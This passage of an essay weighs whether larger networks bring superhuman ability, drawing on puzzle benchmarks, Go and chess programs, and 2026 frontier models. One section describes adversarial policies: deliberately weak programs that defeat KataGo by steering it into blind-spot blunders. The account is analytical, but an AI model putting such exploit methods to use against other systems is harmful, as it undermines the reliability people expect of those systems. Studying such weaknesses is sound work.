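| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Unpublished | 37.0% | 4.9% |
| Grok-4 with reasoning | 1.7 trillion | 66.7% | 16.0% |

ARC-AGI-2 is a harder set of puzzles of the same kind. The Tiny Recursive Model's scores come from Jolicoeur-Martineau's own tests, on puzzles that anyone can download. The organisation behind the puzzles gave her paper first prize and repeats her scores, rounded, in its report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026).

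The 27-million-weight network that made only one pass also beat DeepSeek R1, so much of the small models' advantage over R1 came from training specifically on these puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model also solves about 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle, with colours swapped or grids rotated, and submits the most common answers. The model can't hold a conversation or write a program. Grok-4, a very large model, did better on these puzzles than either small design.

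Within this narrow task, though, more weights can clearly make a network worse. Jolicoeur-Martineau trained versions on 1,000 very difficult Sudoku puzzles and tested them on 423,000 others. The standard version, with two layers, solved 87.4%. A version with four layers, and so twice the weights, solved 79.5%. It used fewer repetitions to keep the total computation about the same. She thinks the larger network memorised its few training examples, which agrees with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that a model can be too large for its data. More repetition also helped only up to a point. Raising the equivalent depth from 20 layers per round to 42 improved the score from 81.9% to 87.4%, but raising it to 72 reduced the score to 84.2%.

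### Which part of the design did the work

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model uses one network that updates often and another that updates rarely, to imitate brain regions that work at different speeds. ARC Prize analysed the model in August 2025 (*Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, 2026). According to Jolicoeur-Martineau, the analysis found that the two-speed arrangement raised accuracy only from 35.7% to 39.0%. Most of the benefit came from training the model to improve its answer over several rounds, which raised accuracy from 19% to 39%.

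Jolicoeur-Martineau then found that the repetition within each round could matter much more if training used all its steps. Training had adjusted the earlier model's weights using only the last two steps. Using all of them raised the Sudoku score from 56.5% to 87.4%. She also replaced the two networks with one that did both jobs, which halved the number of weights and raised the score from 82.4% to 87.4%.

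These results give some support to the design claim, because the model improved when she removed the features meant to imitate the brain. They also show why comparing model sizes can mislead. The gain came from repeated computation and a better training method, and neither requires a larger network.

### The argument against repeating one unit

Seol argues that regions of the human cortex are suited to different functions because they differ in their layers, cell types and connections. A transformer repeats one kind of block, whether it is processing text, images or sound. Its attention step finds related items in a sequence, which Seol compares to the work of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that links people, places and events in memory. In Seol's view, adding blocks would give a model more of this ability, but not the separate mechanisms that people have for controlling attention,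 maintaining working memory or combining the senses. Seol thinks a mixture of experts has the same weakness, since all its experts are the same type of network.

Seol accepts that silicon could do what neurons do, provided its parts are suitably organised, and does not claim that machines must imitate the brain cell by cell. The argument therefore counts against the scaling claim but not against the possibility claim.

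The strongest engineering evidence for Seol's view comes from image recognition. A convolutional network applies the same small detector at every position in an image, so it needs less training data because it doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each corner. Transformers don't have this structure built in, and they did worse than convolutional networks when researchers trained both on medium-sized collections of images. They caught up when trained on much more data.

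Seol's argument fits the findings about depth in language models well but the robot experiments badly. The larger Qwen model seemed to spread the smaller one's computation over more layers, and the later layers of Llama mostly refined predictions. In the robot experiments, as Wang and colleagues added more layers of the same kind, the humanoid progressed from falling over to walking and then to vaulting a wall. The critic estimated the distance to a goal in a straight line, even through walls, when it had 4 layers, but followed the shape of the maze when it had 64.

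The Tiny Recursive Model is another difficulty for Seol's argument. It repeats the same two layers hundreds of times, and it did better with one network for both jobs than with two separate ones. Identical units can also take on different roles through training, as the attention heads did in the experiments by Baherwani and colleagues. But Jolicoeur-Martineau's experiments with the model support Seol on another point, because no single structure was best at both Sudoku and mazes. A version without attention was best at Sudoku but solved no mazes, while the version with attention solved 85.3% of them.

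Seol could reply that walking and vaulting are new behaviours but not new functions, because the network still performs the same kind of computation. That reply would make the argument much harder to test, since anyone could redescribe a new ability as more of an old one. It would also make the argument less relevant to the scaling claim, which is about what larger systems can do, not how they do it.

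Seol's paper reports no experiments, but it proposes one. Engineers would build a system from five different modules, including separate ones for vision, working memory and control, and compare it with a uniform transformer that had the same number of weights and the same amount of training data and computation. If the modular system did clearly better, that would show that its structure was responsible. To show that the uniform design could not perform a function at all, the engineers would also have to enlarge the transformer and find that it still failed.

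## Board games, where performance above the human level can be measured

Seol proposes comparing a uniform network with a modular one. Researchers would ideally do this with a test on which the better system could score above any person. Many tests have a top score that people reach or nearly reach, so they can't measure how far a machine surpasses people. In a board game, the only upper limit is perfect play, which in chess and Go is well above anything humans have achieved.

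The Elo scale covers beginners, world champions and programs, because a rating depends only on results against other rated players. A player rated 200 points above an opponent wins about three games in four. Researchers can enlarge the network inside a program, leave the rest unchanged and play the new version against the old one, which makes games an unusually direct test of scaling.

### How AlphaGo Zero learned Go

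Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the game from its rules, without any human games to copy. It repeats the following cycle:

1. A neural network takes in the stones on the board and the recent history of the game. It produces a probability for each possible move and a value that estimates who will win.
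2. Before each move, a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search explores possible continuations. It runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play to a position the search has not yet examined, gets the network's value for that position and adds it to the running average of every move on the way there.
3. The program chooses a move that the search visited often. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends and the rules determine the winner.
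4. Training brings the network's probabilities closer to the search's visit counts, and its value closer to the actual result.
5. The new network replaces the old one if it wins more than 55% of 400 test games. The program then plays another 25,000 games against itself.

At each point in a simulation, the search picks the move with the highest sum of its average value so far and a bonus:

bonus = c × P × √(total visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

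P is the probability the network gave the move, and c is a constant. With c = 1 and 100 visits in total, an untried move with a 10% probability gets a bonus of 1. A move with a 50% probability gets only about 0.08 if the search has tried it 60 times. The search therefore starts with moves the network gave high probabilities but eventually tries the others.

The quantity that training reduces in step 4 is, apart from a small penalty on large weights:

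error = (z − v)² − Σ π ln p

Here z is +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is the network's value estimate, π is each move's share of the search's visits, and p is the network's probability for that move. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone, so the network has a somewhat stronger player to imitate.

### What size, search and training each contributed

The first version of AlphaGo Zero had 20 blocks of layers. It trained for three days on 4.9 million games and then beat AlphaGo Lee 100 games to 0. A second version had 40 blocks and trained for 40 days on 29 million games. Silver and colleagues rated it in a tournament with 5 seconds of thinking time per move.

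| Program | Elo rating | Results against people |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks | 5,185 | – |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 | Beat top professionals 60–0 online |
| AlphaGo Lee | 3,739 | Beat the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 |
| AlphaGo Fan | 3,144 | Beat the European champion Fan Hui |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40 blocks, no search | 3,055 | – |

The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) puts AlphaGo Zero more than 1,500 rating points above the best human players, which would put their ratings below about 3,700. AlphaGo Lee's 4–1 win over Lee Sedol is consistent with a similar rating for him, about 3,500, though five games are a poor measure.

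If these estimates are right, AlphaGo Zero's network was weaker than the best humans without search, and search added 2,130 points, which took the program far past them. Search uses inference compute, and enlarging the network doesn't add search. But the network also learned from search during training, so its rating of 3,055 already includes some of the benefit of search.

Comparing the two versions doesn't isolate the effect of the extra blocks, because the larger network also trained for much longer. The 100–0 result does allow a rough estimate of the combined effect of size and training. A player who wins 100 games out of 100 very probably has a true winning chance of at least 97%, which corresponds to a rating lead of at least about 600 points. That puts the 20-block version above roughly 4,300, so the two changes together added perhaps 900 points at most. This estimate is uncertain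 because the match allowed two hours of thinking time and the tournament only seconds.

Design changes had effects of a similar size. AlphaGo Lee used one network to choose moves and another to judge positions. Silver and colleagues trained several designs on the same games and found that combining the two networks added about 600 points. Using residual blocks, which add their output to their input as a transformer's layers do, added over 600 more. AlphaGo Lee's networks had only 12 layers, so some of the second gain may have come from greater depth.

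Another comparison kept the architecture the same but changed the training data. A network trained on human experts' games predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero's network did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within a day of starting to train.

AlphaGo Zero also learned in a different order from people. Human beginners learn about ladders, sequences of captures that can run across the whole board, among the first things, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. It rediscovered standard human corner sequences and later favored variations unknown to professionals. This supports the design claim, at least for Go, since the program passed the human level by a route quite unlike a person's.

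DeepMind then applied the same method to chess and the Japanese game shogi with its program AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) notes that earlier superhuman chess programs were so specialised that adapting them to other problems took a lot of work. AlphaZero's learning method was general, though each trained network could play only one game. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, a leading chess program, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew 72.

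### Scaling laws in small games

Because AlphaGo Zero was expensive to train, researchers have used simpler games to study the effect of size. In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained about 200 networks to play Hex, in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of a board. The networks ranged from a single unit to 8 layers of 1,024 units, and the boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9.

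Jones took the rating of the strongest network at each amount of training compute. Between random play and perfect play, this rating rose by about 500 points for every tenfold increase in compute. A player with twice the compute of its opponent would therefore win about 70% of games, which Jones rounds to two-thirds. Enlarging the board by one row and column multiplied the compute needed for perfect play by about seven, so a 9 × 9 board took roughly 118,000 times as much as a 3 × 3 board.

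Performance improved smoothly, without the sudden leaps that researchers have reported in language models. Results on small boards predicted results on larger ones. However, the best rating at each level of compute could come from a wider network, a deeper one or a longer training run, so this trend doesn't isolate the effect of any one architectural parameter.

Jones also varied how much the programs searched during play. Each tenfold increase in training compute let a program play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search, until no search was left to remove. Jones suggests that training and search trade off so evenly because search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve play in all of them.

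Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, did isolate size. They used AlphaZero's method on Connect Four and on Pentago, a game in which players try to place five pieces in a row and rotate a quarter of the board after each turn. They kept the depth constant and varied the width from 4 to 256 units, training every network for the same number of steps. When training was long enough not to hold the networks back, a network with N₁ weights could expect this score against one with N₂:

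expected score = 1 / (1 + (N₂/N₁)^0.88)

The exponent is 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago. A network with twice as many weights as its opponent should score 65%, and one with ten times as many should score 88%. In Connect Four, the trend continued until the networks were within 10 points of a perfect player.

This is some of the clearest evidence that increasing an architectural parameter can improve performance to the best possible level. Networks trained in the same way might share weaknesses that games against one another would hide, so Neumann and Gros also rated their Connect Four networks against versions of a perfect solver weakened to different degrees. They found almost the same exponent.

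The larger networks had the advantage of more compute per move, though, because every network ran 300 simulations and each simulation takes more compute with a larger network. When Neumann and Gros gave all the networks the same inference compute, the larger ones ran fewer simulations, and beyond a certain size, larger networks no longer played better. That size rose with the amount of compute allowed.

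Training compute had a weaker effect than in Hex. With the best network size for each amount of compute, a tenfold increase in compute added about 220 points, compared with 500 in Jones's study. Neumann and Gros don't know why, but they note that Jones increased depth as well as width. They also found that the best network size grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in compute, which is similar to the rules for language models. If their trend applied to Go and chess, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero would have been up to a hundred times too small for the compute used to train them. They caution that the games and the network designs may be too different for this comparison.

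### Games in which larger networks play worse

In two other games, the trend held only up to a certain network size. Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, trained networks on checkers and on Oware, a traditional game in which players capture seeds from one another. Beyond that size, larger networks were weaker. They had not reached perfect play, since Oware networks trained with different settings achieved higher ratings.

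The suggested cause is how these games end. In Connect Four the board fills up, so most late positions are rare. In checkers and Oware the board empties and many different games reach the same few endings, so a program playing itself sees some late positions very often. Those positions matter little, because even a simple search can find the right move in them.

In Oware, larger networks judged late positions better and early positions worse. The largest network improved on early positions at first, then got worse as training continued. Neumann and Gros think it forgot the openings while learning the endings. Openings may be easier to forget because their values shift as the players improve, while the correct value of a late position hardly changes during training.

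The explanation is incomplete, because removing late turns from the training data didn't solve the problem. Large networks may still be suited to Oware, since other training settings also produced stronger players. But the results show that a larger network can need a different training procedure before its extra capacity helps.

### Chess without search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a network could play chess without search. They took positions from 10 million online games and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced 15 billion estimates. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates. The program scores every legal move with the transformer and plays the highest-scoring one.

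| Player | Weights | Rating without search | Rating with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | 9 million | 2,025 | – |
| Medium transformer | 136 million | 2,259 | – |
| Large transformer | 270 million | 2,299 | – |
| AlphaZero's value network | 27.6 million | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero's value network | – | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Stockfish, as used to label the data | – | – | 2,711 |

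Increasing the number of weights thirtyfold added 274 points, or about 185 for each tenfold increase. That is roughly half the gain in Connect Four, though the training method was also different. The largest model solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, and only 1.33% of the puzzles' starting positions were in the training data, so the models weren't simply recalling positions.

Ruoss and colleagues thought that a deeper network might learn to look further ahead, one layer at a time. With the number of weights held constant, models with 16 layers solved more puzzles than those with 2, 4 or 8, but models with 32 layers did slightly worse than those with 16.

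The largest model still rated about 400 points below Stockfish. Ruoss and colleagues don't know whether larger models would close the gap or whether a new design is needed. Results from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor to AlphaZero, suggest that design matters. Without search, its value network was stronger than their largest transformer. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), by Daniel Monroe and the Leela team, describes a later transformer that they designed for playing strength. According to Ruoss and colleagues, Leela transformers of comparable size beat theirs with less computation.

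The experiment also exposed a weakness of the Elo scale. On the website Lichess, the largest model earned 2,895 against people, which is grandmaster level, but only 2,299 against other programs. On a single consistent scale, the difference would represent odds of about 30 to 1. People and programs seldom play each other there, so the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. People also tend to resign in lost positions, whereas programs play on and give the model a chance to make a mistake. To prevent such mistakes, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the model's best moves in some overwhelmingly won positions.

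### Students that become better than their teachers

Ruoss and colleagues expected their method to produce a player no better than Stockfish, because it learned only from Stockfish's evaluations. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) asked when a model can become better than all the players it imitates. They trained transformers with 50 million weights to continue written records of online chess games, without giving them the board positions or the rules. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1,000, another on games by players rated up to 1,300, and a third on games by players rated up to 1,500.

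The first two models reached about 1,500, well above any of their teachers, but only at a low temperature, a setting that makes a model choose its most probable move almost every time. At normal temperature, a model that imitates its teachers perfectly picks each move as often as they do. Its average result is therefore the average of theirs, which can't be higher than the best teacher's.

Sampling at low temperature works like a majority vote. Suppose that in some position 40% of players would choose the best move and 15% would choose each of four bad moves. A model that imitates these players exactly would find the best move 40% of the time, but a model that always picks the most popular move would find it every time. Zhang and colleagues found that most of the improvement came from a small share of positions, probably the ones that decide games.

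Like a vote over repeated tries, the method can't correct a mistake that is more common among the players than the right answer. This may explain why the third model did not surpass its teachers. Zhang and colleagues attribute that failure to a lack of diversity in the data, and stronger players may make fewer individual blunders for a vote to cancel out. All the models were the same size, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger one would have done better.

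A language model trained on human text could in principle outperform individual writers in the same way. But voting can only select a move that many people already favour. AlphaGo Zero found moves that no human had taught it because its search compared moves by their consequences rather than their popularity.

### Whether the advantage is one of quality

The test of quality set out at the beginning was whether people could match the machine if they had more time or more helpers. Chess and Go are finite, so a person with unlimited time could examine every line of play. In practice nobody could, and it is hard to say whether a program that wins by looking at thousands of positions thinks better than a human or only faster.

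In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) tried to teach AlphaZero's ideas to people. They identified concepts inside AlphaZero, found chess positions that illustrated them and gave the positions to grandmasters as puzzles. For one concept, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's plan in none of four puzzles at first, and in two of four after studying AlphaZero's solutions.

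One of these puzzles illustrates such a concept. The grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first moved it to a more advanced square, which provoked the opponent into advancing a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square, leaving the opponent's pawns with a permanent weakness. After seeing the analysis, the grandmaster agreed that AlphaZero's idea was clever.

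The grandmaster attempted too few puzzles to prove that any learning took place. Someone with a constant one-in-four chance of solving each puzzle would score none out of four and then at least two out of four about 8% of the time. If the grandmaster did learn the idea, then humans can understand it, so AlphaZero's advantage here was not like a human's over a chimpanzee. That doesn't rule out a difference of quality elsewhere, because a concept that no grandmaster could learn would be hard to recognise as a concept. Learning an idea from a machine is also much easier than discovering it.

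### Weak players that beat superhuman programs

A very high rating doesn't guarantee success against every opponent. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to defeat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The attackers did not play Go well, but they won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings by steering the game into situations where KataGo made serious blunders.

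The attack also worked against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it to win consistently without a computer's help. Training KataGo against the attack did not remove the underlying weakness.

As Jones explains, Elo ratings are based on the assumption that if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A usually beats C. This result conflicts with that assumption. KataGo beats strong humans, who would presumably beat an attacker that plays badly, but the attacker beats KataGo. As in rock-paper-scissors, no single list of ratings can describe all three matchups.

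KataGo still plays above the human level against people who play normally, but its ability has gaps that a person who understood the game would probably not have. A definition of superintelligence that requires reliable performance against determined opponents would exclude it, even within Go. The attack also makes ratings less useful for evaluating larger networks, because a network could gain hundreds of rating points against ordinary opponents and keep the same flaw.

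### Conditions that few other problems meet

AlphaGo Zero received the exact rules of Go, which it used to simulate the result of every move it considered. An engineer or a politician has no such simulator and has to act without fully knowing how the world will respond. The network's design also suited Go, since it took in the board as a grid, and the training used the fact that rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value.

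Every game ended with an indisputable winner, so it was always clear whether the program had succeeded. In self-play, the opponent also improves at the same rate as the learner, so the difficulty is always suitable. By contrast, the quality of a scientific theory or a law may remain unclear for decades. A computer can check some other answers exactly, such as formal proofs, but those tasks don't automatically come with an opponent of equal strength.

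Self-play also lets a system generate as much experience as its computing power allows. The larger version of AlphaGo Zero trained on 29 million games. A person playing one game an hour without a break would need about 3,300 years to play that many. By Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, AlphaGo Zero was far less intelligent than a human professional, who becomes strong after a tiny fraction as many games.

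Silver and Hassabis (2017) suggested in *AlphaGo Zero* that similar techniques might work on other structured problems, such as protein folding, energy use and the search for new materials. These problems have something like fixed rules, and a computer can measure success in some of them. The further a problem is from those conditions, the less a program's record at Go predicts what a larger network would achieve on it.

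## What the frontier systems of 2025 and 2026 show

The language models that companies released in 2025 and 2026 prove theorems, write software and operate desktop programs, so they are closer to the general ability that the possibility claim concerns than a program that can only play Go. Researchers can now test whether these models outperform people on many tasks. It is much harder to find out whether size is the reason, because developers rarely publish how large their models are.

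### Learning games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small puzzle games that come without instructions. The player takes one action at a time and must find out by experiment what each action does and how to win. ARC Prize, which also runs the coloured-grid puzzles described earlier, tested the games on about 500 people. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, humans can solve all of the games.

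A player's score depends both on solving the games and on how many actions the player takes compared with a human baseline. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%. That estimate is for the public games, but ARC Prize ranks models on unpublished ones, so it is only roughly comparable with the models' scores.

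When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best language model scored 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives lower scores for two later models, 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. By the end of July, GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%. In September, OpenAI's new flagship, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7%.

The models' methods changed too. Claude Opus 5 translated games into algebra and wrote its own equations for reflections. The Decoder reported that researchers had not seen a model do this before. Astra wrote the mechanics of a game as logical rules and invented a shorthand for planning its moves. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels.

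Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Astra used actions more efficiently than most people when learning these unfamiliar games, but it used energy far less efficiently. The run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098, whereas ARC Prize calculates that a person's brain uses less than a tenth of a cent's worth of electricity per game. Neither comparison counts what the player learned before the test, which for Astra includes an enormous amount of human text.

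People can solve all the games too, so Astra's advantage here is not one of quality. ARC Prize doesn't call Astra an AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems.

### One network with two scores

On the day it published the 62.7% score, ARC Prize also published a score of 99.9% for the same model. The two tests used different harnesses, which are the software that supplies a model's tools and memory and sets the format of the task. In ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories.

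ARC Prize tested Astra at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that affects how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
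| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

At the same level of effort, changing the harness added 36 to 60 points. Raising the effort from medium to maximum in the Standard harness added 24 points and nearly halved the cost, because Astra solved the games in fewer actions. Effort made little difference with the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% even with effort set to none.

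OpenAI had come across the same problem in July. By its account, GPT-5.6 Sol had solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, so its low score on simple puzzle games was surprising. OpenAI found that ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again every turn. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the record of a game exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed the settings so that Sol kept its reasoning and summarised old messages. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

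Neither change added weights, and the context window stayed about the same size. The result fits Seol's distinction between storing information and actively maintaining it. Sol could already store a long record of the game, but it couldn't maintain what it had worked out.

People remember their own earlier thoughts while they play, so the Provider Adapter arguably gives a fairer comparison between Astra and a person. The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies. Chollet, quoted by The Decoder, accepts general-purpose settings that any customer can use, as long as the tester reports the settings and the cost. He rules out software built for this particular test.

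The harness cannot explain all of Astra's success. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol, so OpenAI's changes to the model made a large difference. But nobody can divide the rise from 7.8% to 99.9% neatly between model and harness, because each affects how much the other helps. TNW reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Claude Opus 5 cleared every level, although the model had scored only 30.2% in ARC Prize's tests. If that harness had come first, people might have credited it with the breakthrough and seen Astra as a minor improvement.

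A low score is therefore weak evidence that a network is too small. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% partly because the software kept discarding the model's reasoning. Before July, someone could reasonably have concluded from that score that learning a new game required a much larger network or a different design.

### Mathematics problems with known answers

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. Its hardest problems, Tier 4, are research-level. When Epoch released Tier 4 in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In June 2026 Epoch published a new version of FrontierMath that corrected errors in 42% of all its problems and had 43 problems in Tier 4. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the new Tier 4, which corresponds to 42 of the 43 problems.

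Each problem's author already knew the answer, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a machine can solve problems that people can't. Astra's score does show great breadth, because few mathematicians could work at research level in so many areas. On this test, Astra is therefore well above the level of any one person, but its advantage over an organised group that included the people who wrote the problems is mainly speed.

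Differences of a few points between models mean little. According to TNW, *Fortune* compared archived copies of OpenAI's announcement and found that the FrontierMath score for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had changed from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. OpenAI told *Fortune* that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points, depending on the version of the model, the software around it and the run. The rise from 5% to 98% in a little over a year is far too large for this variation to explain.

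### Problems that people had not solved

Open problems are a better test of the possibility claim, because nobody knows the answers in advance. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), AI systems had made significant autonomous contributions to research mathematics by July 2026. Its example is the unit distance problem, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946. The problem concerns how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In August, OpenAI announced that Astra, which it had not yet released, had solved ten major open problems.

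Announcements like this don't show how often a system fails, because the developer chooses the problems and decides which results to publish. Ten solutions would be much less impressive after a thousand attempts than after twenty. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoided this by fixing the list of problems beforehand. Thomas Bloom maintains a website of Erdős's problems. He selected 68 of the 652 that were still open, based on their interest and difficulty.

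A system solves a problem by proving or disproving its conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Epoch AI (2026) gives each model one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Adamczewski and Bloom tested five systems, and Astra solved 2 of 68 problems (3%).

Whether that is a good result depends on whether Astra is compared with one person or with the whole mathematical profession. Astra was probably better than any person working on the same budget, which would pay for only a few hours of a professional mathematician's time. Hardly anyone could settle an open Erdős problem that quickly. Astra also solved two problems that the whole profession had not solved over several decades, but it failed at 66 others.

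By 29 October 2026, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved. This count includes solutions by people, with or without help from AI, so it doesn't measure what AI did alone. But Erdős died in 1996, so all the problems had been open for about thirty years or more, and mathematicians are unlikely to have solved so many in two months without much help from AI. According to Epoch AI, the newest training data of any model it tested dated from June 2026, before any of the solutions, so the models couldn't have learned the answers in training.

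It is less clear that these solutions show a difference of quality. Some of Erdős's problems attracted great effort, but others received little. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom started his list in 2023 because he had trouble tracking which problems people had solved and which they had forgotten. A machine that solves a neglected problem may only have been the first to spend enough time on it. If mathematicians can follow the resulting proof, the idea is also within human reach, as AlphaZero's chess ideas may have been. Solving a famous problem that many specialists had worked on for years would be stronger evidence.

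Some results may also depend less on the newest model than they first appeared to. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, quotes the observation that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable have since proved one of Astra's ten results, the existence of nonsofic groups, in ordinary chat sessions. On this account, the main obstacle was often that nobody had asked a model the right question. These two models had an advantage, though, because whoever asked them already knew that an answer was within reach.

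### How far anyone has checked the proofs

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts written by a model it had not released. Many include Lean proofs, and OpenAI has warned that the results without them could contain errors. Human referees will have to read those results, and mathematics papers often take months to review.

A Lean proof removes most of the doubt about the reasoning, but someone still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem. For example, if a conjecture is about all large numbers but its Lean translation accidentally covers every number, including zero, a system could disprove the translation by showing that it fails for zero. Lean would accept the disproof, but the original conjecture would still be open. thezvi makes this point about Astra's ten results and adds that they looked good so far. Epoch and Bloom reduced the risk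 for the Erdős problems by fixing the formal statements before testing any system.

The number of manuscripts is impressive, but it mostly measures speed. Given enough time, a large mathematics department could match a model that produces 722 minor results. A single correct proof of a theorem that generations of specialists had failed to prove would be stronger evidence of quality.

### Where the same systems fall short

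Astra's abilities are much more uneven than a person's. Someone who could solve nearly every problem in FrontierMath would seldom have trouble with routine office work, but OpenAI reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using a computer, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse, scoring 65.7% and taking about 75 minutes per task, but Astra's score was still well below its score for research-level mathematics.

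Current models are also poor at recognising what they don't know. Artificial Analysis's test of factual recall, AA-Omniscience, subtracts points for wrong answers and runs from −100 to +100. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place with a score of only 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). A model that answered every question and got 77% of them right would receive the same score. Few people know as many obscure facts as these models, but a competent expert would be more willing to admit ignorance. TNW reports that Astra's hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis's knowledge test was 51%, down from 92% for the model it replaced.

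Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. This is a considerable achievement for a robot, but a human worker who failed with one part in every 25 would probably lose the job. The robot uses a model designed for robotics, so the result is weak evidence of what Astra could do with a mechanical arm.

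A model's abilities also don't necessarily improve together. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3 in the Standard harness, and Astra scored 62.7%. Yet the two models had the same score on the version of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index then in use, which combines several tests. Astra was better at long pieces of knowledge work, but TNW lists declines in banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts. This is the correlation obstacle that Chalmers described. Someone who saw only the ARC-AGI-3 results would have expected a much larger general improvement.

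Many of the strongest results come from tasks where success is as clear as in Go, such as Lean proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 games. Banking support has no comparable test of success. A customer may be satisfied with bad advice, and nobody may notice the mistake until months later.

Software security lies somewhere in between. OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in the Firefox web browser, PYMNTS reports. Programmers had been examining Firefox's public code for years and had evidently missed them. But programmers can understand such flaws once someone points them out, and would probably have found many of them eventually, so the model's advantage, though valuable, is in speed and thoroughness.

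The most capable systems of 2026 are thus well above most people in several fields and above any individual in breadth, but below competent people at some ordinary tasks. They don't meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, which requires superiority in virtually every domain. They are stronger evidence for the design claim, because transformers don't reproduce the architecture of a brain and now do some work that only specialists could do a few years ago.

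### Why new releases do not isolate size

When a company releases a better model, it has usually changed the training data, the training method and the amount of reasoning as well as the number of weights. OpenAI attributes Astra to "years of research and big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Pre-training is the initial training on text. A larger network could be one of those bets, but so could better data or a longer training run.

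Laboratories can separate these causes with controlled experiments, but outsiders see only the finished products. OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the number of weights in their leading models, including Anthropic's Mythos class.

Larger models generally cost more to run, but price is an imperfect substitute for published size. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* put OpenAI's new GPT-6.2 Sol level with GPT-6 Astra on its index, at about 15% of the cost per task. Astra was less than three months old. GPT-6.2 Sol costs $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a fifth of Astra's launch prices. The rest of the saving suggests that it also used about a quarter fewer tokens. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* also mentions better results with fewer output tokens.

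GPT-6.2 Sol may well be a smaller network than GPT-6 Astra, in which case design and training made up for the difference. But a company can also lower its prices by using better chips, serving more customers at once or accepting less profit. OpenAI cut Astra's price by 20% when it moved to version 6.2, but the network did not necessarily shrink by 20%.

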